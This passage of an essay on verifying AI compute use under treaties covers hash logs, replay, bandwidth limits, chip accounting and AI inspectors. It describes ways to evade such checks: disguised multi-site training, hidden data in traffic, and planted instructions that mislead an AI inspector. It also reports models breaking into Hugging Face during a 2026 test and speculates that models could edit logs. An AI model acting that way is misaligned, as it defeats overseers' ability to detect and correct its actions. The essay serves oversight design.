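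Cankaya raises a similar problem in the draft for MIRI, which is that a hash mismatch can be accidental. Cankaya wants tests to identify the usual false alarms, and an agreed procedure that ends with a finding of either error or malice, but doesn't specify the details of that procedure. Two rival states would need to settle them before they switched the system on, because afterwards each would have a stake in the outcome of the first case.

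Another reader asked whether the scheme would forbid training across several data centres, and suggested matching the hashes leaving one site with those arriving at another. In the forum discussion, Cankaya called this a tricky case because the sites exchange enormous amounts of data over links that are hard to secure. The auditor could sample the links at random, but Cankaya expects future data centres to be large enough to make training across sites unnecessary.

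That may be true for honest operators, but a cheater might spread its training across sites to avoid attention. *Beyond Training* points to training methods that need little communication and can make each site look as if it were doing something other than AI work.

A third objection was that exact replay fails if any part of the software gives varying results. After Cankaya cited several software packages that already give repeatable answers, the critic conceded that this was less of a burden for inference. For training, the critic still expected high costs, which would give operators a reason to move their work to hardware outside the scheme and so create some of the unlogged computing the scheme was meant to detect.

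One commenter preferred to start with cheap, coarse signals that cloud providers already collect. A verdict of "potentially training" would then lead to an inspection and wouldn't have to prove anything. The commenter disclosed having applied to work on a related project.

### Ruling out training without reading the work

An auditor who only wants to know whether a cluster is training a frontier model may not need to see its jobs. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes testing for a property that, its authors argue, inference naturally has and frontier training can't have.

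A service can compute each answer separately, using a fixed model and a small input. A query of 1,000 tokens takes up about 4 kB. A training step also needs everything the previous steps changed, which for the 100-billion-parameter model means a full checkpoint of 1.4 TB, 350 million times as much. If a data centre can show that all its work splits into small, separate pieces, that rules out a frontier training run. The proposal would let operators prove this without revealing confidential information, and it argues that even a training method designed to cheat couldn't pass the check.

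Limits on network speed rely on a similar difference between training and inference. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which bandwidth limits separated the two. These limits are simpler than taps because the auditor needs only information about the communication and doesn't have to analyse its content. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a design that divides chips into small groups and gives each group enough bandwidth for inference but too little for frontier training. The design also sends each query to a randomly chosen group, which makes it harder to spread training across groups.

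These methods would do little about the clinical job. It runs on a single chip for 80 minutes, so a limit on traffic between groups of chips would hardly affect it. The auditor also can't learn from them whether someone is using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose.

### What logged traffic can still carry

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates about 40 megabits of hidden data per second for a cluster of 200,000 chips. This is a worst case that assumes the cluster runs at full capacity and the attacker controls every answer.

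The main defence is exact replay, which requires the operator to log the composition of each batch, the software versions and the random seeds. Cankaya and colleagues also suggest adding a little noise to the model's token scores, putting packets in a fixed order, and screening the records for suspicious failure rates. They don't expect to eliminate the hidden capacity. A hidden job could still get a very short result out, so they want separate checks on how the operator uses its chips. Resource accounting is one such check, and taps on the network inside the data centre could be another.

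### Data centres nobody declared

None of this applies to a site the auditor doesn't know about. The tap paper excludes undeclared sites from its scope. A reader of the forum version objected that the auditor would at least need to track chips. Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important but considered the solutions more political than technical.

A search for unlogged work can start with chip sales. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that computing resources can be measured and that only a small number of companies have the most powerful ones. Suppose manufacturers have sold 120,000 H100s to buyers in one country. Registered data centres hold 112,000, and owners can document that they scrapped or exported another 3,000. The missing 5,000 are only 4% of the total, but they could complete the 9 × 10^24-operation training run in about six weeks.

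Electricity use is better evidence for large sites than for small ones. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 5,000 chips draw 7 megawatts, which could pass for a factory's demand. A hundred thousand chips would draw 140 megawatts, which is much harder to attribute to something else. Inspectors can then visit a site that stands out, if the agreement gives them access.

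Whistleblowers can tell inspectors where to look, and they can also provide evidence to check against the log. For example, an engineer could give the auditor the hash of a model that the company uses internally. If no record in the log contains that hash, the company has to explain where the model came from.

Most of these methods cannot cover personal computers. *Beyond Training* points out that when someone runs a downloaded model on a consumer machine, there is no shared network or host to monitor. A logging scheme for large jobs will therefore miss these runs.

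### Reading the records

A complete and truthful log is useful only if someone reads it, and Berke and colleagues found that institutions have little capacity to review even the audit trails of DNA designs. In the draft for MIRI, Cankaya expects a treaty system to screen millions of jobs a day, so software would have to do most of the reading.

Early versions of such software exist. Hausenloy and Li built an inspector from a Claude model. It reads measurements of a chip's power, memory, temperature and activity, and returns a verdict with a confidence level and the signals it relied on. In their demonstration, it judged whether a job was training or inference and how large the model was. Agentic Witnessing lets a language model read an operator's private files but allows it to answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which limits how much it can leak. The paper warns that text in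 the files could contain instructions meant to mislead the inspector.

Auditors can also check old records with better software as it becomes available. If the rules require operators to keep the original records, an operator that wants to hide something has to fool future auditors as well as present ones.

A further problem is that the model itself can misbehave, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face in a July 2026 test. A commenter on the forum version asked about an honest operator whose model does harm through permitted channels. The records would be true, so the traffic would match its hashes. The threat of punishment might not deter the model either, since it may not care about being caught later.

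A signed job record for a test like that one would identify the model and configuration and contain a root over the agents' messages and commands. An auditor could confirm that nobody had edited those messages and commands, but would have to read the originals to discover a break-in. The AI company would hold the originals. The victim would have only its own server logs, which could show the connections but not the job behind them. Investigators would need both sets of records, with clocks that agreed closely enough to match events between them.

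Both sets of records would also have to survive intact. If the models could write to the machine that held the log, they could change any entry made since the last witnessed root, possibly including those from the most important hour. And if the victim kept its server logs for 30 days and the AI company began its search on day 40, the server logs from the incident would already be gone.

A signed log would save investigators from having to prove that the messages were genuine, but they would still have to read them. At two minutes each, 10,000 messages would take one person more than eight weeks of full-time work. An AI inspector could sort them much faster, but the models under investigation would have written those messages and could have included instructions to the inspector.
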